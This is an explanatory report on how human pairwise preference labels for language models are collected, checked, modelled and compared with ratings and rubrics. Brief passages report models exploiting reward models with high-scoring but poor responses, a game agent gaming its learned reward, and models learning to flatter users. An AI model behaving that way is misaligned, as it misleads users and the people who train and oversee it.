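# Human Annotation of Pairwise Preferences: Quality, Cost, and When It Is Needed

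## What is a pairwise preference label, and what is it used for?

A pairwise preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person judged better. Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect tens of thousands of these labels. They use them to train models towards responses that people like and to rank finished models against one another. The person who compares the responses, called the annotator, may be a paid contractor, a volunteer or an ordinary user of the product.

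*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents some 40,000 comparisons collected for the chip maker NVIDIA, and its annotation guidelines include an example about who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. The first response says that Spain won on July 13th in Munich, and the second says that England won on July 14th in Berlin. Spain won on July 14th in Berlin, so the first response contains two mistakes and the second only one. Under the guidelines, the annotator should still choose the first, because the user wanted to know the winner. A label for this pair would contain the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but would not correct the date or the city.

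A "chosen" response is one judged better than the alternative shown, and it may still be wrong. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback, that a model can still learn from a comparison when all the responses are correct or all are incorrect. The public description of NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3* dataset includes a real example. A user wanted a JavaScript program that scrambles text by reversing the order of the words, reversing the letters of each word, and then inserting each word's first letter between every pair of letters. Given the word "cat", the first program would produce "ttatc". The second skips the last step and would produce "tac". Three annotators all preferred the first program, rating it slightly better, better and much better, and the overall label was "better". But the first program inserts t, the first letter of the reversed word,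 and the user may well have meant c. In separate written feedback, one annotator called this a mistake, while another found the instruction ambiguous and the code fully correct.

### Why people compare answers

A computer can check some results, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests, so a developer can reward a model for getting them right without asking anyone's opinion. No such test exists for an engaging story, where readers care about creativity, pace and plot, as Wang and colleagues point out. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish that two chatbots wrote for the same prompt. One rhymes neatly throughout, while the other is looser and has a joke about a three-second memory. Most readers will have a favourite, but very few could write down the rule behind their choice, let alone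 precisely enough to train a model on it.

Developers also pay people to write good answers, called demonstrations, and train the model to imitate them, usually at an earlier stage of training. But Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, observe that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For some tasks, people can't feasibly give a demonstration. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, give the example of robots with many joints and very nonhuman bodies, which a person can watch and assess but could hardly steer.

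The idea that judging a result is easier than producing one is a working intuition, and it depends on the annotator seeing enough to judge. Christiano and colleagues trained a program to play the Atari game Qbert from human comparisons of clips one to two seconds long. The program never got past the first level, and the researchers suspected that the clips were too confusing to evaluate.

### From psychology to chatbots

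Paired comparisons were used for measurement long before language models existed. In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a method for turning them into measurements. In 1928, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo described a model for rating chess players from the results of their games. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it is now named after them. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces this history and describes the model's use in wine tasting, font selection and university rankings. Thurstone's approach converts a gap in strength into a probability using a normal curve instead of Bradley and Terry's logistic one, but in practice the two usually give very similar results.

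Christiano and colleagues brought the method to modern neural networks. Their annotators watched pairs of clips from simulated robots and video games and chose between them, typically in three to five seconds. One network learned to predict these choices, while a second learned behavior that the first scored highly. The researchers themselves made 900 comparisons in under an hour, and from these a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips without anyone having written a formula for a backflip.

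Three years later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to text, using 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. In 61% of cases, people preferred the summaries of its smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to those written by the posts' own authors. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the gain came from the models learning to write longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time.

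*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to requests of every kind, producing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each ranking was then split into pairs, so four responses gave six pairs and nine gave 36. The annotators preferred the output of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. Because these annotators came from the pool that had supplied the training labels, Ouyang and colleagues also hired a separate group who had produced no training data. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues described the model as fitted to the stated preferences of a specific group of people, mostly their annotators and researchers,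 rather than to "human values" in general.

### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

A label only records who won. To train on it, developers need a way to get from wins to scores, and most use the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose that each response has a score r. The probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

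Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs such a score. It is usually itself a language model, with its last layer swapped for one that produces a single number. Training compares its scores with the labels through a loss, a measure of error that training tries to make small:

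loss = −log P(chosen over rejected), averaged over all the labelled pairs

Suppose the reward model scores A higher than B by 1, which implies a 0.73 probability that the annotator prefers A. The loss for that pair is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator chose A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the annotator chose B. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score gap has a magnitude equal to the probability the model gave to the other outcome, which is 0.27 when the label confirms the model's ranking and 0.73 when it contradicts it. Surprising labels therefore have more influence on the scores, whether they are correct or mistaken.

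The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both changes nothing. Rafailov and colleagues state more generally that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. A score of 2.3 therefore has no meaning in isolation, and the labels do not determine whether an answer scoring 2.3 on one prompt is better than an answer scoring 1.9 on another. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that the answers written by their annotators averaged 0.

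The model also assumes a lot about people. It implies that preference odds multiply along a chain, so if annotators prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, they must prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they prefer C to A instead, no set of scores can fit all three comparisons. Lambert argues that real preferences routinely break such rules, because they shift with context and framing and reduce many qualities to one number. Under the formula, the chance of a mistake also approaches zero as the gap between two scores grows, but tired annotators make mistakes even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues accounted for this by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which leaves a 5% chance of a wrong label on even the most lopsided pair.

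Despite this, the model is still used. It requires only a choice from the annotator, and it provides a single number to increase during training.

### What the labels are used for

In the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model stands in for the annotator. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. This can run for many thousands of responses without any further human judgment. The reward model is a rough copy of the annotators, though, and a language model pushed hard enough will find responses that score well and read badly. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from each score:

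reward = r(response) − β × log(p(response) / p₀(response))

Here p is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, p₀ is the probability that the model gave it before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting point, which keeps its responses close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained to score.

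Collecting new labels during training helps with the same problem. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start, one program learned to avoid losing points in the game Pong but not to score any, and its rallies went on indefinitely. The reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. For language models, the corresponding practice is to collect on-policy data, meaning comparisons between responses written by the model being trained or a closely related one. Lambert considers this important for good results but notes that the need for it is not well documented.

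Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the penalised reward above and worked out which language model would maximise it. For that ideal model, the score of a response equals β × log(p / p₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry formula sees only differences, the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the language model's own probabilities, with this gap in place of the difference between two reward scores:

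gap = β × [log(p(chosen) / p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected))]

If β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, the gap is log 4, or 1.39, and the implied chance that an annotator prefers the chosen response is 80%. Training raises this probability across the dataset, without a scoring network or reinforcement learning. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the standard procedure on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. Because DPO uses the same labels as the standard procedure, errors in those labels affect it too.

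People also use preference labels to rank models. The simplest measure is a win rate. For example, Ouyang and colleagues' annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. To rank many models, one can fit a Bradley–Terry score to each model rather than to each response, much as chess federations rate players. A gap of 1 between two Bradley–Terry scores equals about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, asks visitors to compare two models' answers to the same prompt and builds a leaderboard from their votes. Lambert reports that Arena's annualized revenue reached about $100 million in 2026, roughly eight months after it began selling such comparisons to companies.

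### How to measure agreement

If two annotators look at the same pair, they may choose differently. The agreement rate is how often they choose the same response. It is easy to read and easy to overrate, because two people who flipped coins would agree half the time. Chance-corrected agreement removes that head start. The best-known version, Cohen's kappa, divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

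kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If annotators agree on 73% of pairs, close to the rate Ouyang and colleagues found, and guessing would produce 50% agreement, kappa is 0.23 / 0.50, or 0.46. The 73% that a score gap of 1 produces is a different quantity, the chance that an annotator picks the higher-scored response. Two annotators who each independently picked that response 73% of the time would agree on only 61% of pairs.

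Chance agreement can differ from 50%. Cohen's kappa estimates it from how often each annotator uses each answer. If both choose the response on the left 80% of the time, they will agree on 68% of pairs by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and the same 73% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.16.

Several related measures suit other kinds of data. Weighted kappa is for graded labels, and gives more weight to a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" than to one between "slightly better" and "slightly worse". Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, even if some of them skipped items. The intraclass correlation is for numerical ratings, and gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from differences between annotators and random error. Values from different measures are not directly comparable, and a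 value also depends on whether it was computed before or after the data were filtered. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, but they computed it after dropping outlying judgments and discarding the pairs on which annotators disagreed most.

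## How are comparisons collected and checked?

Few developers publish how they collect their labels. Lambert considers label collection one of the most opaque parts of training with human feedback, and reports that as of 2026 no open model had been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent public collections are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, and the HelpSteer3-Preference paper describes the process in enough detail to trace a label from the prompt to the finished dataset.

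### Prompts and responses

Wang and colleagues used prompts that people had sent to a chatbot. Coding and non-English prompts came from ShareGPT, about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered by April 2023. General and scientific prompts came from WildChat-1M, a million conversations collected up to April 2024. The researchers sampled WildChat by topic and complexity, which keeps rare and difficult requests from being underrepresented. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) describe a similar procedure for the previous dataset in *HelpSteer2*. They sorted prompts into about 1,000 topics, drew evenly from each, and gave the most complex prompts double weight.

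Under the guidelines, annotators flag and skip any prompt that contains personal information, asks for medical, legal or financial advice, or depends on events after July 2024. A reward model trained only on this dataset therefore gets no direct training on what makes medical advice good.

Each remaining prompt had responses from two different models, drawn from a pool of 17 that ranged from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters to Nemotron 4 with 340 billion. Many conversations had several turns, and in these the researchers replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with replies from their own pool. A user's follow-up message could then refer to something no longer in the conversation, but the researchers read about a hundred such conversations and found this rare. Annotators judged only the last reply.

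### The screen and the scale

An annotator first rates each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and explains the helpfulness rating in 50 to 250 words. The annotator then compares the two responses. Annotators may use a search engine to check facts, but may not use chatbots.

The comparison uses a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero. "Slightly better" is for minor differences or matters of taste, "better" is for a clear but moderate gap, and "much better" is for large gaps, such as a correct answer against one with a major mistake. A separate option, "neither response is valid", is for pairs so bad that picking a winner would be pointless.

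Under the guidelines, an annotator who finds the responses equal must still choose, and should slightly prefer the shorter one. This makes annotators look harder for a difference, and every choice can be used in a Bradley–Terry loss. However, some "slightly better" labels then reflect the length rule rather than a preference. Other collectors allow ties. Lambert describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle, as well as early work on language models that used eight-point scales to rule out ties and then reduced the answers to a win or loss for training.

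The strength of a label also depends on who collects it. Scale AI recruited the annotators for the general, science and coding pairs, and their merged labels cluster around −2 and +2. Another vendor, Translated, handled the multilingual pairs, whose labels cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give firmer judgments, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier and the responses closer in quality. The same label may therefore not indicate the same strength of preference when it comes from different vendors.

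Finally, the annotator writes a reason of 10 to 50 words. These reasons help show what people were judging. About half contain words about correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and about half contain words about clarity and structure. Nearly a third mention length or detail. In the science pairs, 62% mention correctness. These counts use a list of common keywords, so they miss reasons phrased in other ways.

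### From several judgments to one label

Three to five people judged each pair independently. To merge their scores, the researchers first discarded any pair that even one annotator had marked "neither valid". They then kept the three scores closest to one another, and discarded the pair if those three still spanned more than two points. The label is the average of the three, rounded to a whole number. On invented scores, the rules work out like this:

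| Scores | What the rules do | Label |
|---|---|---|
| −3, −2, −1 | keep all three | −2 |
| +2, +2, +1, −1, −2 | keep +2, +2, +1 | +2 |
| −1, +1, +1 | keep all three; the average is 0.33 | 0 |
| −3, +1, +2 | spread of five points | pair discarded |

The dataset contains zeros even though annotators could not choose zero. Wang and colleagues published these pairs but left them out when training reward models. In the second row, two of the five annotators preferred the other response, but the final label does not reflect their preference. The rule treats such annotators the same way whether they were careless or had different tastes, and it also raises the agreement figures computed afterwards.

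For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues assigned three annotators to each response and added two more when the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Each response had 3.41 annotators on average. After the vendor's checks and their own, they discarded roughly half of all the annotations collected.

### On-policy data and weekly batches

A pool of 17 models makes sense for a public dataset, because nobody knows which model other people will train with it. A developer improving a single model has reason to prefer on-policy data, meaning comparisons between that model's own responses. Suppose an older model often got dates wrong, while its successor gets them right but pads its answers. Labels on the older model's responses would mostly teach the reward model to spot wrong dates, and would teach it little about padding, which now needs correcting. Lambert cites research in which comparisons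 from the model's own family worked better for training than popular datasets built from many models' responses.

On-policy collection makes the annotators' schedule depend on the training team's. Lambert describes a typical smaller vendor contract as worth about $500,000, with data delivered in six weekly batches. The team uses the first batches for calibration. It reads them to find where annotators have misunderstood the instructions, and expects to discard more of this data than of later batches. For instance, while collecting HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had to clarify whether a response's coherence depends on earlier turns in the conversation, and how to rate helpfulness when the user's request is unclear.

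By the fourth or fifth week, the team hopes to see the labels improving its model, which requires training on each batch as it arrives. Meta collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 such batches. A team that can't train this quickly has little feedback to give the vendor, and it may spend the last weeks paying for comparisons between responses from a model it no longer trusts. Postponing is also difficult because vendors schedule their annotators weeks or months ahead, especially for mathematics and code.

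### Votes from users

Companies can also collect comparisons from the users of their chat products. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers to a question and prompts them to pick the better one. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) argues that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, which may concern subjects a hired annotator knows nothing about.

Paid annotators have to guess what the user wanted, and OpenAI makes that guess a formal part of the job. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports from internal documents that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what they believe the user was asking for, and then rate and critique a set of responses. This lets paid annotators judge real prompts, but it reduces users' privacy. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI filters the conversations first, but the company acknowledges that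 sensitive details can get through.

Lambert mentions a reason to have different people write the prompts and judge the answers. People who judge answers to their own prompts may reward a model for agreeing with them, and a model trained on those labels may learn to flatter users.

Public arenas offer free use of AI systems in exchange for votes. *Music Arena* (Kim, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes one for systems that turn a text prompt into music. Users write their own prompts, hear two tracks, and choose between A, B, a tie and "both are bad". To discourage careless votes, the site unlocks the voting buttons only after the user has listened to at least four seconds of each track. To reduce bias, it delivers both tracks at the same moment, so a fast system gains no advantage, and shows the systems' names only after the vote. But the site also rewards a decisive vote with a download of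 the preferred track, which gives users a reason to avoid the tie button. The researchers expect Americans and AI enthusiasts to be overrepresented among users.

Users are numerous and cost little, but they receive no training or guidelines. Lambert was once shown two ChatGPT answers so similar in content that the choice between them could hardly mean much. A platform also can't plant test questions among a user's own prompts or ask the user to judge everything twice, though it can do both with paid annotators.

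### Tests, planted pairs and repeated pairs

Some projects screen annotators before any labelling begins. For the original HelpSteer dataset, NVIDIA's annotators took a training course and did preliminary assignments, and only those who passed could join the project. HelpSteer3-Preference added specialist pools, which required a relevant degree for science, work experience in software engineering for code, and fluency for the 13 languages other than English. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. For HelpSteer2, the vendor had people review every annotation at least twice and removed the work of annotators who consistently disagreed with the others.

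Collectors can also plant pairs with known answers, such as the two responses about Euro 2024, where the guidelines state which one should win. Ten such pairs will almost always catch someone who guesses on every pair, since the chance of guessing all ten correctly is 1 in 1,024. But someone who guesses on only a fifth of pairs will pass all ten about 35% of the time. Only clear-cut pairs have known answers, so this method tests whether annotators are paying attention but does little to test their judgment in close cases.

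For close cases, the obvious check is to have an expert label the same pairs. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, show why this works poorly. In their model, an annotator judges a share η of pairs with care and flips a coin on the rest. The chance of agreeing with the expert is

P(agree) = 1/2 + c × η / 2

where c measures how clear-cut the pairs are and how far the expert shares the general taste. Suppose that on every pair 70% of people would choose the first response, and that the expert has the same 70% chance of choosing it. Then c is 4 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.16. An annotator who takes care over 95% of pairs will agree with the expert 57.6% of the time, and one who takes care over only 80% will agree 56.4% of the time. No small sample can separate the two. On three of the four real datasets that Liu and colleagues examined, even the best possible test would need between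 100 and 500 audited pairs per annotator. A company with the money to have experts check that many pairs might as well hire the experts to do the labelling.

Their alternative is to show annotators some of the same pairs again and measure test–retest consistency. The corresponding formula is

P(same choice) = 1/2 + (1 − δ) × η / 2

where δ is the share of pairs on which even a careful annotator's second choice is effectively a coin flip. If δ is 0.1, the more careful annotator in the example repeats the same choice 93% of the time and the less careful one 86%. A gap of seven points is far easier to detect than a gap of one. Differences in taste don't matter either, because the method compares annotators only with themselves.

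Repeated pairs can reveal guessing, but not a bad rule applied consistently, such as always picking the longer response. Finding annotators who follow such a rule still requires planted pairs or outside reviewers. Annotators who remember their earlier choice will also look consistent when a pair is repeated.

### Paying for care

Liu and colleagues also asked how a company should pay annotators when it can judge their care only through such checks. They compared two contracts. The first pays a base salary plus a fixed bonus for passing, for example by giving the same answer on enough of the repeated pairs. The second raises pay in proportion to the share of checks passed.

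Each contract's shortfall is the gap between what the company achieves and what it could achieve if it saw the annotator's care directly. With n checked pairs, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for the bonus and 1/n for proportional pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 would cut it to roughly 44% under the bonus, but to 25% under proportional pay. Proportional pay does better because it rewards a little more care at every level, while a bonus gives annotators a strong reason to take more care near the threshold but almost no reason when they are well above or below it.

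Earlier theory favoured the bonus, but it assumed that workers choose from a short list of effort levels. Annotators can be slightly more or less careful, so the newer assumption that effort varies continuously seems to fit them better. These are still theorems about an idealised annotator who dislikes risk and finds care tiring. Liu and colleagues did not test the two contracts on real annotators.

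### Estimating reliability from agreement

When several people label the same pairs, their agreement shows who is reliable, even if nobody knows the right answers. A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method for this in 1979, motivated by errors in patient records. It alternates between estimating the correct answers and estimating each person's accuracy, using each estimate to improve the other.

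Suppose that Ann, Ben and Cal label the same 100 pairs. They all agree on 45. Ben stands alone against the other two on 21 pairs, Cal on another 21, and Ann on 13. A simplified version of the method goes as follows:

1. Treat the majority choice as correct. Ann's accuracy is then 87%, and Ben's and Cal's is 79%.
2. Turn the accuracies into odds. Ann's are 0.87/0.13, or 6.7, and Ben's and Cal's are 3.8 each. For each pair, multiply the odds of the people on one side and divide by the odds of those on the other. Where Ann stands alone, the odds that she is right are 6.7 / (3.8 × 3.8), or 0.47, which is a probability of 32%.
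3. Work out the accuracies again, but count each choice as correct only to the extent that it is probably correct. Ann now scores 85%, and Ben and Cal 74%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

| | Ann's accuracy | Ben's and Cal's accuracy | Chance that Ann is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| After one round | 85% | 74% | 41% |
| After two rounds | 85% | 73% | 45% |
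| Final values | 90% | 70% | 62% |

By the end, Ann's vote outweighs the other two combined, because Ben and Cal each agree with Ann on 66 pairs but with each other on only 58, not much more than expected by chance. If all three are trying to give the same answers, Ann must be right more often. The full method also estimates how common each answer is and allows for annotators making one kind of mistake more often than another.

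The method can even use deliberately wrong choices. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, quotes a contractor for several AI companies who admitted to either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. If someone picked the worse response 90% of the time, their odds of picking the better one would be 1 to 9, so the method would count each of their choices as evidence for the other response. It can't use random choices, because they carry no information about which response is better.

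The method assumes that each pair has one right answer and that people make their mistakes independently. If Ann has different tastes from Ben and Cal, her disagreements with them will be counted as errors. If Ben and Cal share a bias, such as a liking for long answers, their agreement will be counted as accuracy. The method also needs each person to judge many pairs that others have judged too. On the published pairs of HelpSteer3-Preference, the average annotator made only about 19 to 32 judgments, which is little evidence about any one person.

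With user votes, there is no overlap at all, because each user judges answers to different prompts. Cai and Li get around this by taking the two responses from a stronger and a weaker model. Attentive users should prefer the stronger model more often, while careless ones will split their votes evenly:

P(vote for stronger model) = 1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here η is the user's attentiveness, and μ is how often fully attentive users prefer the stronger model. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user will choose the stronger model in about 37 of 50 votes, and a careless one in about 25. An algorithm in the same family as Dawid and Skene's estimates η for each user.

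Cai and Li simulated 400 users with 50 votes each. They dropped the fifth of users who seemed least attentive and trained a model on the remaining votes with DPO. In four settings, this filtering raised the model's win rate against its untrained version by one to six percentage points, for example from 58% to 64%. When both responses came from the same model, filtering made no difference, because attentive and careless users then split their votes in the same way.

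The users were simulated. A reward model generated the attentive choices and coin flips generated the rest, so all attentive users had the same preferences. In a real product, users who prefer the weaker model's style would look inattentive, and so would users whose questions are so easy that both models answer them equally well. This kind of filtering could remove unusual users along with inattentive ones.

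### Annotators who let a chatbot answer

A more recent problem is that some annotators secretly have a chatbot do the work. The buyer then pays for human judgment but gets AI feedback, which the buyer could have produced directly. Relying on agreement makes the problem worse, because annotators who consult the same chatbot will agree with one another, and the Dawid–Skene method will rate them as highly reliable.

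The practice is common enough for companies to police it. Cox spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects in September 2026, and two said people had lost their work for using AI. One said it happened "all the time". A contractor who admitted using AI shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, a company that recruits such contractors, said its contracts prohibit the practice and it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. These accounts are not enough to estimate the share of contractors who use AI, because projects can involve more than ten thousand people and not everyone who does it is necessarily caught.

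*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (June 2026) offers rough evidence from a neighbouring field. It surveyed researchers who had paid crowd workers to write free text, and 44 of 100 had noticed answers written by a language model. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, which suggests that some of the others had missed such answers.

Reviewers mostly look for signs of AI use in the writing. In the survey, the most common signs were an AI-like style, answers that were too fluent or generic, and strong similarity between different workers' answers. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects also watch for repetitive wording, punctuation typical of AI text, and work finished suspiciously fast. Under their instructions, they must not use automatic AI detectors, which are considered unreliable. They must weigh all the signs together and never reveal what made them suspicious.

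Reviewers can inspect the written reasons in HelpSteer3-Preference, and both vendors took measures against chatbot use. But the guidelines required a fixed opening phrase and banned the first person and grammatical mistakes, so reasons that annotators wrote themselves may look rather like a chatbot's.

If an annotator has a chatbot choose between A and B, there is no writing style in the answer to reveal it. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test for this case. The buyer of the data also has a chatbot label the pairs, then checks whether annotators agree with one another in ways that the chatbot's labels can't explain.

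One check for annotators who copy a chatbot uses only the pairs on which the buyer's chatbot chose A. The score is how often two annotators agree on the same pair, minus how often one annotator's choice on one pair matches the other's choice on a different pair. For example, two honest annotators might both choose A on 60% of these pairs, both choose B on 20%, and differ on the rest, with each choosing A 70% of the time overall. They agree on the same pair 80% of the time, but their choices on different pairs match only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The difference of 22 points reflects something both people saw in the particular responses. Two annotators who copied the chatbot would choose A every time, so both figures would be 100% and their score would be zero. A copier compared with an honest annotator also scores zero, since both figures are 70%.

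Zhang and colleagues checked the test's assumptions on two datasets of subjective labels and five language models, then tried the test on simulated cheaters. It was more robust than the alternatives they compared across mixed groups of honest and dishonest workers. The test works best when the buyer uses the same chatbot as the annotators, but the buyer can only guess which one that is. It is suited to simple cheating, where people copy or guess on some of their pairs. Annotators who form their own opinion and then selectively blend it with the chatbot's are much harder to catch, and the researchers expect that finding them may require checking many labels against trusted answers.

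## Is choosing between two responses better than scoring each one?

NVIDIA's annotators rated each response on a five-point scale before comparing the two. A third format is the rubric, a written list of criteria, each worth some points. An annotator or an AI judge (a language model that grades responses) checks a single response against the list.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do about a baby's fever. A comparison might record that response A is better than response B. With ratings, A might get a 4 and B a 3. A rubric might show that both responses say which temperatures are dangerous, but only A asks how old the baby is.

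### What each format costs and where it fails

The formats grow at different rates as the number of responses to a prompt rises:

| Format | 4 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Compare every pair | 6 comparisons | 45 comparisons |
| Rate each response | 4 ratings | 10 ratings |
| Check each response against 15 criteria | 60 checks | 150 checks |

Comparing every pair of k responses takes k(k − 1)/2 judgments. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, had four responses per prompt and chose independent ratings partly because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of responses. But annotators don't need to compare every pair, because a Bradley–Terry model can rank two responses that were never compared directly by using their comparisons with the same other responses. Kinnear, Jones and Davies, in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 datasets built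 this way and found that ten comparisons per item were generally sufficient. For 100 essays, that is at most 1,000 comparisons instead of 4,950.

Writing a rubric is usually the most expensive part of using one. Each prompt needs its own list of criteria, and *Rubricon* (2026) reports that expert-written rubrics in four datasets average between 7.4 and 30.5 criteria, depending on the dataset. Once written, a rubric can be used to score any number of responses to that prompt.

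Each format also has a typical failure. A comparison doesn't show whether either response is good, so a pair of excellent responses and a pair of dangerous ones can get the same label. A rating depends on the annotator's own standard, so one person may give a 3 to a response that another would give a 4. A rubric covers only what its author thought to include.

### Ratings and preferences on the same pairs

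*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides both ratings and comparisons for the responses in HelpSteer2. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the gap in helpfulness ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale can't record a small difference between two responses that both deserve a 3.

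Some of those preferences are probably due to chance, because annotators who saw no difference still had to choose one response. Three people choosing at random will all pick the same response a quarter of the time. Among five people, at least three will always agree, and the rule for merging judgments keeps the three closest scores. The share of equally rated pairs with a real difference may therefore be well below 45.5%.

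The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter model. They tested them on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score:

| Training labels | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
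| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the loss for each pair by the strength of the preference, on a scale from 1 to 3. With that change, comparisons did about as well as ratings. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format matters less than whether training uses all the information in the labels. Their early attempts to convert ratings into preferences worked less well than asking for preferences directly.

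The resulting reward models still differ in what their scores mean. The model trained on ratings mostly gives scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every response that scores below 3. The final comparison-based model gave scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on the test, and those scores are useful only for ranking responses to the same prompt.

A single judge can also give conflicting results when it scores responses and when it compares them. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had an AI model both score videos of robots and compare them in pairs. In 20% of the pairs labelled both ways, the video with the higher score lost the direct comparison. The researchers found that the comparisons matched human judgments better, so they kept those and adjusted the scores to fit.

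### JudgmentBench: lawyers using both formats

The most direct test of pairwise comparison against rubric scoring comes from law. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience to assess AI-written answers to 30 legal tasks, such as revising an indemnification clause in a client's favour and drafting questions for a first client interview. Harvey, a legal AI company, supplied the tasks and expert-written rubrics of 2 to 26 criteria.

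To test whether lawyers could recover the right order, the researchers needed answers whose order of quality they already knew. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three levels ("excellent", "good" and "intermediate") by asking for the corresponding level of analytical depth, precision, completeness, clear reasoning, judgment and nuance. They generated 50 versions of each answer at each level.

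For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each of the three levels. The lawyer either scored all three answers against the rubric or compared all three pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyer then switched format for the next task. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| How often individual judgments favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
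| Mean rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the pooled judgments put the three levels in the intended order, and 0 means no relation to that order. The comparisons come close to 1, even though individual comparisons were right only two times in three, because they were pooled. Each pair of levels on each task had 17 comparisons on average, and if each comparison is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority will be right about 93% of the time.

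Pooling can't fix rubric scoring in the same way. If a rubric gives no points for nuance, adding more lawyers makes the scores more precise but still leaves nuance out. Even when all the rubric scores for a task were averaged, the higher of two levels scored better in only 53% to 60% of tasks, depending on the pair of levels.

Three answers require either three comparisons or three rubric scores, so comparing took less than half as long as scoring. With six answers, lawyers who compared every pair would lose that advantage. At the median speeds, the 15 comparisons would take 29 minutes and the six rubric scores 28.

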